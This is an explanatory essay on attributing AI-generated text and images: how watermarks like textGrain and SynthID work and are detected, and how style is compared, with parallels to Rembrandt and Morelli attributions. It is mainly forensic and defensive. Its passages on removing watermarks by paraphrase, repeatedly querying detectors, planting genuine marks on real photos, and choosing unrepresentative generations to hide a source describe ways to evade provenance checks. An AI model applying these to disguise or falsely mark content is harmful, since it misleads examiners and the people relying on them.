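OpenAI can make the sets more lopsided to strengthen the signal, but this reduces variety. In this example, the key removes about 30% of the entropy (the uncertainty over which word comes next). Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, call the permitted share the entropy budget.

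To compare languages, OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English and translated them into the other 23 official EU languages. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, detection rates ranged from 42.2% for Romanian texts to 69.0% for Spanish texts. OpenAI then strengthened the mark in languages where the detection rate was below 60%, which raised their rates. Rijo reports a separate test on psychology texts, in which the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages.

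The way a provider runs its model also affects how well its watermark can be detected. Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested several schemes on 200-token answers from an open model, with a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1% and equal variety in the answers. The detection rate was 89% for both SynthID-Text and textGrain. It fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain when the researchers turned on speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. With OpenAI's own recipe, which gives up some of the speed, the rate for textGrain was 84%. Sander and colleagues were promoting a rival scheme, and the companies' actual settings may perform better. Still, the drop is large enough that a detection rate measured on one pipeline can't be assumed to hold for the same watermark on another.

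### Why short, factual and code outputs carry little signal

All of these methods depend on the model having more than one plausible next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word is almost certainly "Mathematica". If its probability is 99.9% and a green list gives every other word a bonus of 2, the model still picks it 99.3% of the time, so that position provides almost no evidence of a watermark.

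Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, which have few words, and in factual texts, where few words have real alternatives. OpenAI reports substantially lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content does not require watermarks in outputs under 200 tokens or in code snippets.

Experts disagree somewhat about how much room code leaves for a watermark. Anthropic expects the mark to have a negligible effect on the code itself, since a wrong token can break a program, though the mark can appear in the comments. Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of room, because a programmer can choose variable names and spacing, and write $a+b$ or $b+a$. Both can be right, because a long program written from scratch offers many such choices, while a ten-line correction to someone else's program offers very few.

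How much choice a mark needs depends on its design. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analyse texts of $n$ tokens in which the probability of departing from the model's top choice shrinks as $n^{-q}$. In unedited text, a version of textGrain with a fixed number of adjusted sets is detectable in the long run only if $q$ is below 1/2, while Aaronson's scheme is detectable whenever $q$ is below 1. Very roughly, a 10,000-token text would need more than a hundred such departures for textGrain and more than a handful for Aaronson's scheme. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a scheme that keeps as much randomness as textGrain and is detectable where textGrain is not, so the weakness comes from textGrain's particular construction.

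### SynthID in images, video and audio

Google's image watermark has the same brand name as its text watermark but works differently. One neural network, the encoder, makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and a second network, the decoder, looks for them. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with all its current and future image models. For video, Google marks the frames and the soundtrack separately, and for audio it puts the signal in the sound itself. Some pictures, such as flat-colour logos, stay unmarked because the changes would be visible.

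The decoder produces a score that indicates whether a mark is present. It can also read a payload, a string of bits that distinguishes one customer or deployment from another. A damaged image can still test positive after its payload has become unreadable.

The best published figures are for SynthID-O, a version for Google's partners. Google DeepMind tested it against 30 kinds of alteration, including compression, cropping, rotation, added noise and colour changes. With the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, the decoder found 99.72% of marked images under worst-case alterations, and the next best method found 83.37%. When the researchers combined several alterations at full strength, the rates were 98.06% and 55.96%. These are the developer's own results, and nobody has published equivalent figures for the public detector. They are still far better than any rate for text, because a 512-by-512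 image has more than 260,000 pixels that software can alter slightly without anyone noticing.

In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone who signs in can test an image, video or audio file, but not text, for SynthID. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced it as a tool for content from Google and its industry partners. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists the companies covered as Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and South Korea's Kakao. Google had named the voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter in May, but it was not among the four, so a negative result for a voice recording does not rule out ElevenLabs' tools.

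A positive result on the site means that an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. A positive result was more specific in January 2026, when Google's detector tied the badge in the food delivery hoax to Google's AI. OpenAI began putting SynthID in its images in May, so an examiner now has to consider OpenAI too. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for signals associated with OpenAI, so running both tools can help distinguish the two companies' output.

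### What a positive result identifies

A positive result usually identifies a provider's tool. Of the seven questions, it answers the one about the provider and, if the mark covers a single line of models such as Claude, the one about the family. It does not identify the version, operator or user, or measure the human contribution.

The last limit causes the most trouble, because the strength of the mark depends on how many words the model chose, not on whose ideas they express. If a student writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark. If the student writes in English and asks Claude to correct only the punctuation, the mark may be too weak to detect. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. Similarly, a news photograph of a real event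 can test positive if someone used an AI tool to remove a lamp post from it.

Each company has its own key, so Claude's detector cannot be used to tell whether a text came from Gemini or ChatGPT. An examiner therefore has to run several detectors. Watermark tests suit open sets because every detector can return a negative. With three independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the probability that at least one wrongly flags an unmarked text is about 3%. The examiner should therefore report every detector used, including those that found nothing.

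### Whether any mark encodes the version

No provider's public description of a deployed text watermark mentions a code for the model version. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a mark. Anthropic says its mark holds no information about the user, organisation or chat, but does not say whether different Claude models use different keys.

It would be technically easy to include the model version in an image's watermark. SynthID-O has a payload of 136 bits, and 16 bits could distinguish 65,536 versions. A company could assign a code to each release, much as British assay offices used a different letter for each year. But the public site shows users only whether an image has a watermark, or which segments of a video or recording have one. If a payload contains a version code, the examiner would have to get it from the company.

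Text has much less room for a watermark. Suppose a provider wanted to store an eight-bit version code in 200 tokens, with 25 tokens for each bit. It would use a key to favour one half of the vocabulary for a 0 and the other half for a 1. If 65% of tokens fell in the intended half, a majority count would misread each bit about 6% of the time, and the detector would recover all eight bits in only about 60% of texts. Longer texts and error-correcting codes would help. *HiMark* (2026) reports more accurate recovery of multi-bit messages than earlier methods.

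Aaronson has suggested that a watermark could identify the model and carry a few more bits of information, and called a timestamp an interesting idea. A provider could also change its key at intervals, so the matching key would show roughly when the model generated the text. Both remain possibilities, so for now an examiner has to establish the version from records or by testing candidate models.

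### What a negative result leaves open

A negative result is weak evidence even when the suspected source definitely adds a mark. In OpenAI's language test, the detector missed 31% of Spanish texts with a textGrain mark, and it should return a negative for 99% of unmarked ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.31/0.99, so a negative is about a third as probable for marked text as for unmarked text. For Romanian before strengthening, the ratio is 0.58, so a negative hardly changes the odds that the text is marked. A positive is 69 times as probable for marked Spanish text as for unmarked text.

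Those ratios don't apply to text that never had a mark. A ChatGPT user in Madrid should get marked Spanish text, but a user in Mexico City gets unmarked text by default, so a negative result on the second user's text is no evidence against ChatGPT. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had begun to watermark text when the article about Scott Shambaugh appeared in February 2026, so their detectors could not have shown which company's model wrote it.

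Open models are another gap, because anyone who runs one on their own computer controls the software that draws the tokens and can switch the watermark off. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tries to prevent this by building the mark into the model's weights, in the last layer before it scores the tokens. In the paper's tests, the mark survived paraphrasing and further training better than earlier watermarks for open models. But it exists only in models whose developers choose to add it, and most open models an examiner encounters will not have it.

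Editing also weakens a text watermark, and a text may be too short or too predictable to carry one. A negative result is most useful for a long text that is said to be the unedited output of a supported model with default settings. Even then, the examiner needs the provider's miss rate for that kind of text to know how much weight to give the result.

### Who can run the detectors

The public can check pictures and sound but not text. Access in early December 2026 was as follows:

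| Mark | Where it appears | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude text | Supported models, worldwide | Eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, plus some business customers |
| textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text if the customer turns it on | Research, academic and similar institutions, case by case |
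| SynthID in Gemini text | Gemini's text models | A restricted group chosen by Google |
| SynthID in images, video and audio | Media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone, through Google's website |

Anthropic calls its text detector a private preview and plans to widen access. Rijo reports that OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or return false positives. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

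Security is another reason to restrict access to a detector. Someone with unlimited access could keep changing a marked text until it tested negative, or an unmarked one until it tested positive. But the restrictions mean that a student accused on the basis of a watermark usually can't repeat the test, and neither can most individual teachers. Stellman (2026) makes the same complaint about Claude's mark in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Aaronson says that academic colleagues have been asking for a way to check students' work, and he mainly directs them to Pangram, a commercial detector that judges style instead of looking for a watermark.

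Sander and colleagues describe a partial remedy that uses two keys. The provider publishes one, which anyone can use to run a weaker test, and keeps the other private for a full test. A forger who has only the public key can fool the weaker test but should fail the full one.

### Removal, imitation and ideal attribution

People can remove text watermarks fairly easily by translating the text or having another model paraphrase it thoroughly, which replaces the words that carry the signal. Aaronson cites a theoretical result that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can be foolproof. Image watermarks are harder to remove, but Google acknowledges in its guidance that no signal is completely robust.

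A forger may learn enough about a watermark to produce text that passes the test without using the provider's model. A simpler method is to run someone else's work through the provider's tool, which adds a genuine mark. For example, someone who wants to discredit a real photograph could have an AI tool make a trivial edit, then cite the positive result as evidence that the photograph is fake, much as a silversmith might solder a real hallmark into another piece.

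Song and Shahabi's theory of ideal attribution helps define these failures. It combines their ideal ledger of prompts and responses with a fixed rule for which texts count as the provider's. A watermark is meant to give the same yes-or-no answers without the ledger, and each of its guarantees covers a different part of that task.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
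| Undetectability | Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish marked output from ordinary output, so the mark does not harm quality | Whether the detector will find the mark |
| Robustness | The detector still finds a text that differs from a recorded response by no more than a stated amount | Larger changes, such as translation |
| Soundness | The detector does not flag a text that the ledger and the rule would not attribute to the provider | Whether the provider's model composed the ideas |
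| Unforgeability | Nobody can produce a false positive, even with full knowledge of how the detector works | No existing scheme achieves this in its general form |

Most researchers define soundness more narrowly, and promise only that the detector will not flag text written independently of the key. Song and Shahabi object that hardly anyone now writes without any exposure to AI text. A journalist who has read a chatbot's summary may reuse some of its phrases, and those phrases can carry part of the watermark. A false-positive rate measured on books from before 2020 does not account for this kind of reuse.

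The rule must also cover planted texts, such as a page of *The Hobbit* that a user has told the model to repeat. Song and Shahabi exclude responses that the prompt made almost inevitable. Watermarking largely excludes them automatically, because a model that is copying text has no choices in which to leave a signal. In this respect a watermark is better evidence than a match in the provider's stored outputs, which would also include the planted text.

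A reliable watermark also identifies the holder of the key rather than the model. If two companies ran the same open model with different keys, their texts would have the same style, but each company's detector would detect only that company's watermark. A watermark can therefore identify the host when a comparison of style cannot.

The more editing a text watermark survives, the less it protects against forgery. A useful watermark has to survive the replacement of a few words, so someone could delete the "not" from "the company did not know" in a marked statement, and the altered version would still test positive. Where the exact wording matters, the examiner should ask the provider or the account holder for the stored output and compare it word by word with the text in question.

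## Comparing the style of a text

Many texts reach an examiner without records or a testable watermark. The examiner can still compare the text's style with the styles of known models, as connoisseurs do with paintings and artists. Connoisseurs' mistakes show what a reliable comparison needs.

### Morelli's ears and hands

Giovanni Morelli, a nineteenth-century Italian politician and collector, had trained in medicine and comparative anatomy. He reasoned that a pupil or forger who imitates a master concentrates on what everyone notices, such as the subject, composition and colours. He therefore compared minor details that painters produce by habit, especially ears and hands. *Modi Operandi in Rubens's Workshop* (Schmiedlechner, 2021) cites his rule that the Venetian painter Palma Vecchio, who had many imitators, painted large, round ears with a pointed lobe, while Bonifazio always painted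 long ones.

Morelli started from a picture of certain authorship, noted how the painter had drawn these details, and looked for the same forms in the doubtful picture. He also checked the doubtful picture's condition, since a restorer might have repainted the ear. Sloggett reports that more than 45 works in the Dresden gallery had new attributions by the time Morelli finished there. He attributed one of them, a sleeping Venus, to Giorgione, where the gallery had catalogued it as Sassoferrato's copy of a lost Titian.

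Max Friedländer, a specialist in early Netherlandish painting, thought that Morelli was only justifying his intuition after the fact. Friedländer could glance at a picture and declare it a Memling without analysing its forms. In *Connoisseurship and Rembrandt's Paintings*, Van de Wetering (2008) estimates that only about half of the attributions Friedländer made in this way have lasted. Nobody has a comparable figure for Morelli, so this doesn't prove that comparing ears is more reliable than judging at a glance. But a sceptic can check the ears, and a securely documented Palma Vecchio with long ears would count against Morelli's rule.

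### The Rembrandt Research Project

In 1968 a team of Dutch art historians founded the Rembrandt Research Project to establish which paintings were by Rembrandt. Earlier scholars had worked mainly by eye and disagreed widely. Wilhelm Valentiner's catalogues of 1909 and 1921 listed 714 paintings, while Horst Gerson's of 1968 listed 420.

The Rembrandt Research Project team put each painting into one of three categories, described in *Corpus Rubenianum versus Rembrandt Research Project* (Krzyżagórska-Pisarek, 2016). Category A was for paintings it firmly attributed to Rembrandt, B for those it could neither accept nor reject, and C for those it rejected. In the first three volumes, published between 1982 and 1989 and covering his work up to 1642, the team rejected 116 paintings. It accepted one of the twelve paintings attributed to Rembrandt in the Wallace Collection in London.

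The team had expected to find many later forgeries, partly because Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers had recently fooled leading experts. *A Corpus of Rembrandt Paintings IV* (Van de Wetering, 2005) explains how tree-ring dating contradicted this expectation. The wooden panels were old enough to date from Rembrandt's time, and one picture the team had long considered a later imitation was on wood from the same plank as an accepted Rembrandt. Most of the doubtful pictures had probably come from Rembrandt's workshop, where pupils used the same materials and tried to paint as he did. The team therefore had to decide mainly by style which pictures were his.

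Ernst van de Wetering, who joined the project as an assistant and later led it, came to think that his colleagues had imposed too rational a pattern on Rembrandt's style. They assumed that it had developed in an orderly way, so they treated an unusual picture as evidence that he had not painted it, although he experimented throughout his career. They also took agreement among themselves as a sign that they were right. The team rejected a portrait in Braunschweig because its style seemed wrong, despite Rembrandt's signature and the date 1633. According to The Art Newspaper, the project questioned such signatures rather than its own connoisseurship. Van de Wetering later accepted the portrait.

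The four older members withdrew in 1993, and Van de Wetering dropped the three categories. As the National Gallery of Art's *Issues of Attribution in the Rembrandt Workshop* points out, the categories did not cover a picture that Rembrandt began and an assistant finished, or one that a pupil painted and Rembrandt retouched. The gallery's labels include "Rembrandt van Rijn and Workshop", "Rembrandt Workshop", "Follower of Rembrandt van Rijn" and "Style of Rembrandt van Rijn".

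In the sixth and last volume, Van de Wetering reattributed 44 paintings to Rembrandt, more than a third of those that the first three volumes had rejected. He now counted 340 authentic Rembrandts, compared with the 280 that Christian Tümpel had accepted in 1986, according to CODART's *A Corpus of Rembrandt Paintings Volume VI*. Walter Liedtke, a curator at the Metropolitan Museum in New York, said he was unconvinced by the reattributions of his museum's pictures, Artnet News reported. Scholars cannot calculate an error rate for the original team because they still dispute which of its verdicts were errors.

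### What makes a judgment of style testable

Scholars can test a stylistic attribution against a painting's date and materials, as they did with *Girl in a Picture Frame* in Warsaw. Two scholars thought it resembled the work of Rembrandt's pupil Samuel van Hoogstraten. Van de Wetering replied that the picture is dated 1641, and that paint samples showed nobody had added the signature much later. Van Hoogstraten, born in 1627, joined Rembrandt's workshop in 1642 at the earliest, too late for the attribution to hold. The wood also contradicts it, because the panel is poplar, which was rare in Dutch workshops and which Rembrandt is known to have used only around 1640.

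A judgment of style is easier to check if the examiner names the features and comparison works behind it. The comparison works must be reliably attributed to the artist. Van Meegeren's best-known fake did not look much like a Vermeer, so experts declared it an early work, from a period for which they had few examples. Once they accepted it, its odd features became part of their idea of the young Vermeer. The comparison works must also show the artist's full range, or the examiner will reject genuine works for being unusual, as the Rembrandt team did.

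The same precautions apply to AI. If a service secretly sends some requests to another model, the examiner's samples of "Claude" may include another model's texts. If all the samples are news articles, the examiner may mistake the conventions of journalism for the model's own style.

AI attribution has the great advantage that its methods can be tested on texts whose origin is known. An examiner can generate a thousand texts with known models, hide the labels, run the method and count its mistakes. The Rembrandt team could offer only "degrees of probability" (quoted by Krzyżagórska-Pisarek) and had no answer key to check them against.

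### Features that separate one model from another

Modarres and colleagues, whose classifiers could tell eight model families apart, also measured how much each kind of feature in a single response reveals about its source. They used 799 open-ended prompts and put all responses to the same prompt in either the training set or the test set, so that no classifier was tested on a prompt it had seen in training. They then repeated the test after cutting words from the beginning and end of each response and removing its formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

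| Kind of feature | What the software measures | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on stripped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | Sentence and paragraph counts, headings, lists, punctuation, repeated phrases | 52.4% | 25.6% |
| Grammar and vocabulary | Variety of words, use of small words such as "of", sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 60.7% | 49.6% |
| Word choice | How often particular words, word pairs and short runs of letters occur | 80.1% | 67.8% |
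| Meaning | An embedding, the list of numbers that represents what a passage is about | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| All four together | | 81.4% | 67.0% |

A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. Layout is the easiest feature to notice and to lose, since pasting an answer into an email can remove every heading. Word choice is more like Morelli's ears, because few people who tidy up a chatbot's answer would think to change how often it uses "however" or "while". Word choice was the best single kind of feature both before and after the stripping.

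The meaning of an answer can help identify the model that wrote it, because models differ in what they mention. Asked for a holiday destination, one model may tend to suggest Lisbon and another Kyoto. But most of an answer's meaning comes from the question. Modarres and colleagues therefore averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracted the average from each one, which left how each answer differed from the others. This raised the accuracy of attribution using embeddings from 66.0% to 83.8%, higher than the accuracy using all the other features combined. An examiner needs the original prompt to do the same, because every candidate model has to answer it.

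Frontier models can also describe the habits of other models in ordinary language. In the study by Desai and colleagues, frontier models associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and curly quotation marks, and Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes. Gemini's news articles had strings of dramatic adjectives, invented sources, and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. A reader can look for these features in the text. Punctuation deserves the least weight because a word processor can change it.

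### Classifiers and their shortcuts

The usual way to combine such features is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. In its simplest form it gives each family $k$ a score

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{k,i}\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the measured amount of feature $i$ in the text, $w_{k,i}$ is how strongly that feature counts for family $k$, and $b_k$ is a starting value. A spaced dash might add to Claude's score and reduce GPT's. During training, the software adjusts the weights until the right family usually has the highest score.

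A classifier learns whatever separates the training texts, including accidental differences. If the GPT samples happen to be longer than the rest, length will count as evidence for GPT, and the classifier may then attribute a long Gemini essay to GPT. It can still score almost perfectly on more texts of the same kind because they contain the same accidental difference.

### ATLAS and the clipped score

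Ko and colleagues designed ATLAS to depend less on these shortcuts. It learns to predict each family's text separately, rather than learning what distinguishes one family from another. It then checks which family's learned distribution gives the questioned text the highest probability.

1. The researchers take one pretrained language model and leave its weights fixed.
2. For each family they train a small add-on that makes the model better at predicting that family's texts. This produces one imitation of GPT, one of Claude, and so on.
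3. Each imitation reads the questioned text and gives every token a probability, based on the tokens before it.
4. ATLAS compares these probabilities token by token, limits the effect of each comparison, and averages the results.
5. The family with the highest average is the answer.

Once the researchers have collected the training texts, they don't need access to the real GPT or Claude, because the method's imitations of these models provide the probabilities that the companies may not disclose.

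The limit in step 4 is called clipping. With only two candidate families, $k$ and $j$, and leaving out the averaging over several temperatures, the score of family $k$ at token $t$ is

$$r_{k,t} = \min\left(1, \frac{p_k(t)}{p_j(t)}\right)$$

A family scores 1 if it predicted the token at least as well as its rival, and less if it predicted it worse. Suppose that a text has four tokens:

| | Probability under A | Probability under B | Score for A | Score for B |
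|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Token 2 | 30% | 15% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Token 3 | 24% | 12% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Token 4 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average score | | | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the probabilities makes the whole text 12.5 times more probable under B, entirely because of the last token. That token may be a surname from the prompt, which would be weak evidence of authorship. With clipping, A scores higher because it predicted three of the four tokens better.

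Clipping makes the result harder to use as evidence. Multiplying the probabilities gives a likelihood ratio under the two imitations, but comparing clipped scores of 0.75 and 0.63 doesn't. To interpret that difference, the examiner has to check how often texts of known origin produce a difference that large.

### How accuracy falls as conditions change

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on MAABench, their collection of texts by GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Most texts are between 90 and 220 words long, and all five families answered the same prompts. The training texts were news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews, all written by the oldest versions of the models. To vary the conditions, the researchers used patents and answers from the question site Stack Exchange as new domains, and also told the models to write in the role of a particular person.

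| Test conditions | ATLAS | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and versions | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| New domains | 97.97% | 95.31% |
| New versions | 84.30% | 71.98% |
| New domains and new versions | 74.27% | 65.27% |

The methods are about equally accurate in familiar conditions. On new versions, ATLAS is about 12 percentage points more accurate than the other methods, which supports the idea that they rely on shortcuts. But even ATLAS misidentifies the family of about a quarter of the texts when both the domain and the version are new. This last condition is closest to ordinary casework, where an examiner may receive a complaint letter written by a model released last month. A claim of "99.7% accurate" is therefore misleading unless the examiner's reference samples are the same kind of text as the questioned one and come from the same version.

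The drop in accuracy on new model versions resembles the Rembrandt team's mistake of expecting later works to follow from earlier ones. Developers may change the training data and the preferred tone between releases, which can abruptly shift a model family's style. The remedy is to collect new samples after each release.

All of these figures come from a closed set of five model families. Before using ATLAS on a text of unknown origin, an examiner would have to add a threshold for rejecting all five, and measure how often ATLAS still attributes texts from other models, such as Kimi or Grok, to one of them.

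### Naming the source without a list

Desai and colleagues gave their five judging models no list of candidates, no tools and no comparison texts. The models had to rely on what they had learned about styles in training, and their results differed widely.

| Judging model | Developer named correctly: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Developer named correctly: texts from the other eight | Exact model named correctly: all texts |
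|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

High accuracy on the largest developers is less impressive if a judging model names them too readily, because a judge that always answered "OpenAI" would be right about all of OpenAI's texts. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came fairly close to this, mostly answering OpenAI or Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better because it could also tell the three largest developers apart.

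Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but almost never for texts by models released in 2026. Instead, the three strongest judges usually named an older model from the same developer. A model learns other models' styles from text in its training data, which contains little text from recent releases. An examiner can therefore treat the answer as evidence about the developer but should ignore the version number, at least for texts by recent models.

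Removing the list doesn't fully solve the open-set problem. A judging model still chooses among the names in its training data, and it may give a famous one when it can't identify the style.

### Why Kimi K3 passes for Claude

Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all wrongly assigned nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. They made the same mistake with GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese developer, Zhipu. These shared errors are a good reason to share Van de Wetering's distrust of unanimous connoisseurs.

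Unfamiliarity with Kimi does not fully explain the mistake. Fable 5.2 correctly named Kimi's developer, Moonshot, for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3. All three judges noticed the same dry wit in K3's texts as in Claude's. Opus 5.5 also pointed to endings that return to the opening, and Argon pointed to spaced dashes and remarks in brackets. These traits were much rarer in texts by earlier Kimi models. A separate statistical comparison of style found the same shift.

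Distillation would produce this pattern, since the student model learns the words its teacher uses most and its ways of ending a paragraph, along with facts and skills. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude. Elon Musk testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and the judges assigned most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT.

The style evidence alone doesn't prove distillation. Claude's writing is all over the web, so a developer could pick up some of its habits from ordinary training data. The judges also attributed many texts by other open models to Claude while citing few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests that Claude was their default answer.

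Whatever the cause, when Fable 5.2 assigns a text to Claude, this is strong evidence against GPT but almost no evidence against Kimi K3. The likelihood ratio for Claude over GPT is well over 100, because Fable 5.2 hardly ever confuses the two. The ratio for Claude over K3 is at most about 1.1, because Fable 5.2 also assigns nearly all of K3's texts to Claude.

ATLAS has the same difficulty. Ko and colleagues ran it on the outputs of publicly available models with known teachers, and it identified the right teacher every time, even when students of one teacher had different base models. This helps a company that suspects a rival of training on its model's outputs. But because the method reliably finds the teacher in a student's writing, it can't be trusted to show that the teacher itself wrote a text. An examiner might follow the cautious wording of the National Gallery's labels and write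 "Claude, or a model trained on its outputs".

### Students, siblings and lightly adapted models

A student can still be distinguishable from its teacher if the examiner has samples of both. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on three such pairs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Teacher and student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% |
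| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.6% |

The last result is probably weak evidence about deep habits of style. Length and layout alone gave 99.3% for that pair, so the two models must have presented their answers very differently. The other two results are more typical of a student that writes much like its teacher. They also suggest approaching the Kimi problem by collecting texts from K3 and Claude on the same subject and training a classifier on just those two models.

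Sibling models, which come from the same developer and often share training data, can be even harder to tell apart. Of the six Llama pairs, the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 were the hardest, with the classifier reaching 61.4% accuracy. Its accuracy was 66.4% for the large models of Llama 3.1 and 3.3, which is far too low to accuse anyone on the basis of one answer. But if 25 answers all came from the same one of these two models, and the classifier's mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. An account with hundreds of posts therefore gives an examiner much more evidence than a single letter, provided the operator did not switch models.

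The smallest differences arise when someone adapts an existing model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Modarres and colleagues adapted a Llama and a Qwen model to mathematics problems, varied the strength of the adaptation, and found that outputs of the adapted versions remained distinguishable. In this controlled comparison, the researchers had both the original and the adapted models. An examiner would rarely have a private adaptation to sample from, and may not know that it exists.

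### The argument that attribution is impossible

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) argues that attribution to a specific model is provably impossible in realistic settings, even with unlimited text. The proof uses a theory of language learning that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published in 1967. In Gold's setting, a learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from an unknown language and guesses the language after each one. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right language. The paper treats the set of texts a model could produce as a language, so identifying the language means identifying the model.

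The sequence must include every possible text at least once, but an adversary may choose the order and the number of repetitions. The learner must succeed against every such sequence. Under these rules, the answer depends on the candidates:

| Candidates | Models defined only by which texts they can produce | Models that also give each text a probability |
|---|---|---|
| An unlimited number | Impossible | Impossible |
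| A known, finite list | Possible | Impossible in some cases |

A toy example explains the top row. Suppose that one model can produce any string of x's, while others have a maximum length of one, two, three and so on. If the longest string so far has 50 x's, it could have come from the unlimited model or from the one with a maximum of 50. A longer string would rule out the model with a maximum of 50, but not models with higher maximums. Cebrian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning creates a similar problem in practice, because for any finite set of texts someone could train a model to produce only those texts.

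The bottom right cell is the new result. Take two models that can both produce every string of x's, but with different probabilities:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| xx | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| xxx | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| xxxx | 9.4% | 3.1% |

The probabilities follow the same pattern for longer strings. An adversary can present the strings in order of length whichever model is the source, so the learner receives the same sequence in both cases and cannot identify the model.

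The proof is sound, but it depends on the examiner not knowing how often each output occurs. If the examiner instead receives 100 outputs drawn at random, Model 1 should produce a single x about 37 or 38 times and Model 2 about 62 or 63 times. Choosing Model 2 whenever the count exceeds 50 would be wrong in fewer than one case in 100. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples would eventually reveal the difference. But they are wrong to infer that attribution will surely fail in practice if it fails with unlimited, adversarially chosen data, because an ordinary sample contains the information about frequency that their adversary is allowed to remove.

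ATLAS's 99.72% accuracy is compatible with the theorem because the two results concern different tasks. According to the theorem, no method can guarantee the right answer for every set of candidates and every arrangement of the evidence. In the MAABench test, the candidates are five known families, the models generated the texts in the normal way, and a method can make 28 errors in 10,000 and still count as successful.

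Someone who wants to hide a source can generate 500 versions of a message and publish the one that sounds least like the model. The published text is not a random sample of the model's writing, so error rates measured on ordinary texts don't apply to it.

The number of candidates is also a problem. Cebrian and colleagues calculated from 359 models and 112 datasets known in January 2025 that fine-tuning each open model on one dataset at a time could produce more than 30,000 variants, and found that this number was doubling about every six months. Most of these variants are hypothetical and may never have been made, and a fine-tuned Llama still belongs to the Llama family. The growth therefore hinders attribution to an exact model much more than attribution to a family.

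Computing power is a smaller obstacle for a single case. By the same researchers' optimistic estimate, the Frontier supercomputer could score a text of 100,000 tokens against every known model of 2025 in 1.3 seconds. But it would need the weights of all those models, and many companies keep theirs private. In practice, an examiner narrows the list of candidate models with other evidence, such as invoices showing that the operator paid for only two AI services. However, the operator may also have run an open model at home, which the invoices would not show.

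## Examining the physical or digital traces in an image

An image contains traces of how it was made, whereas a text gives an examiner little to study besides its words. A painting's pigments, oil, canvas and wood each have their own history, and a generated picture has patterns among neighbouring pixels that are too faint to see. An instrument or a program can detect these features, which the maker may never have noticed.

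### Titanium white in a forged Campendonk

*Red Picture with Horses* was supposedly a 1914 work by the German Expressionist Heinrich Campendonk. Its owners became suspicious after buying it through the Cologne auction house Lempertz. In March 2008 the Doerner Institute in Munich found titanium white on the painted surface, and a London laboratory confirmed the result later that year, according to Artdaily's *Cologne-based auction house Lempertz charged in sale of false Campendonk painting*. The investigation led to Wolfgang Beltracchi, who had forged this picture and many others.

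Blumenroth, Nieberle and Heydenreich (2014), in *Möglichkeiten und Grenzen kunsttechnologischer Untersuchungen*, explain how instruments establish that such a pigment is present and original:

1. **Find the element.** X-ray fluorescence makes the chemical elements in paint emit X-rays of characteristic energies, without anyone having to take a sample. Measurements at 50 points on the picture showed titanium in many places.
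2. **Identify the compound.** X-ray diffraction on small samples showed that the titanium was in rutile, a crystal form of titanium dioxide that chemists first synthesised in 1938. Painters could already buy another form of titanium white in the 1920s, so the crystal form moved the earliest possible date forward by more than a decade.
3. **Exclude a repair.** A microscope and ultraviolet light reveal later retouching. Together with the spread of the titanium, they ruled out a restorer's repair as its only source.

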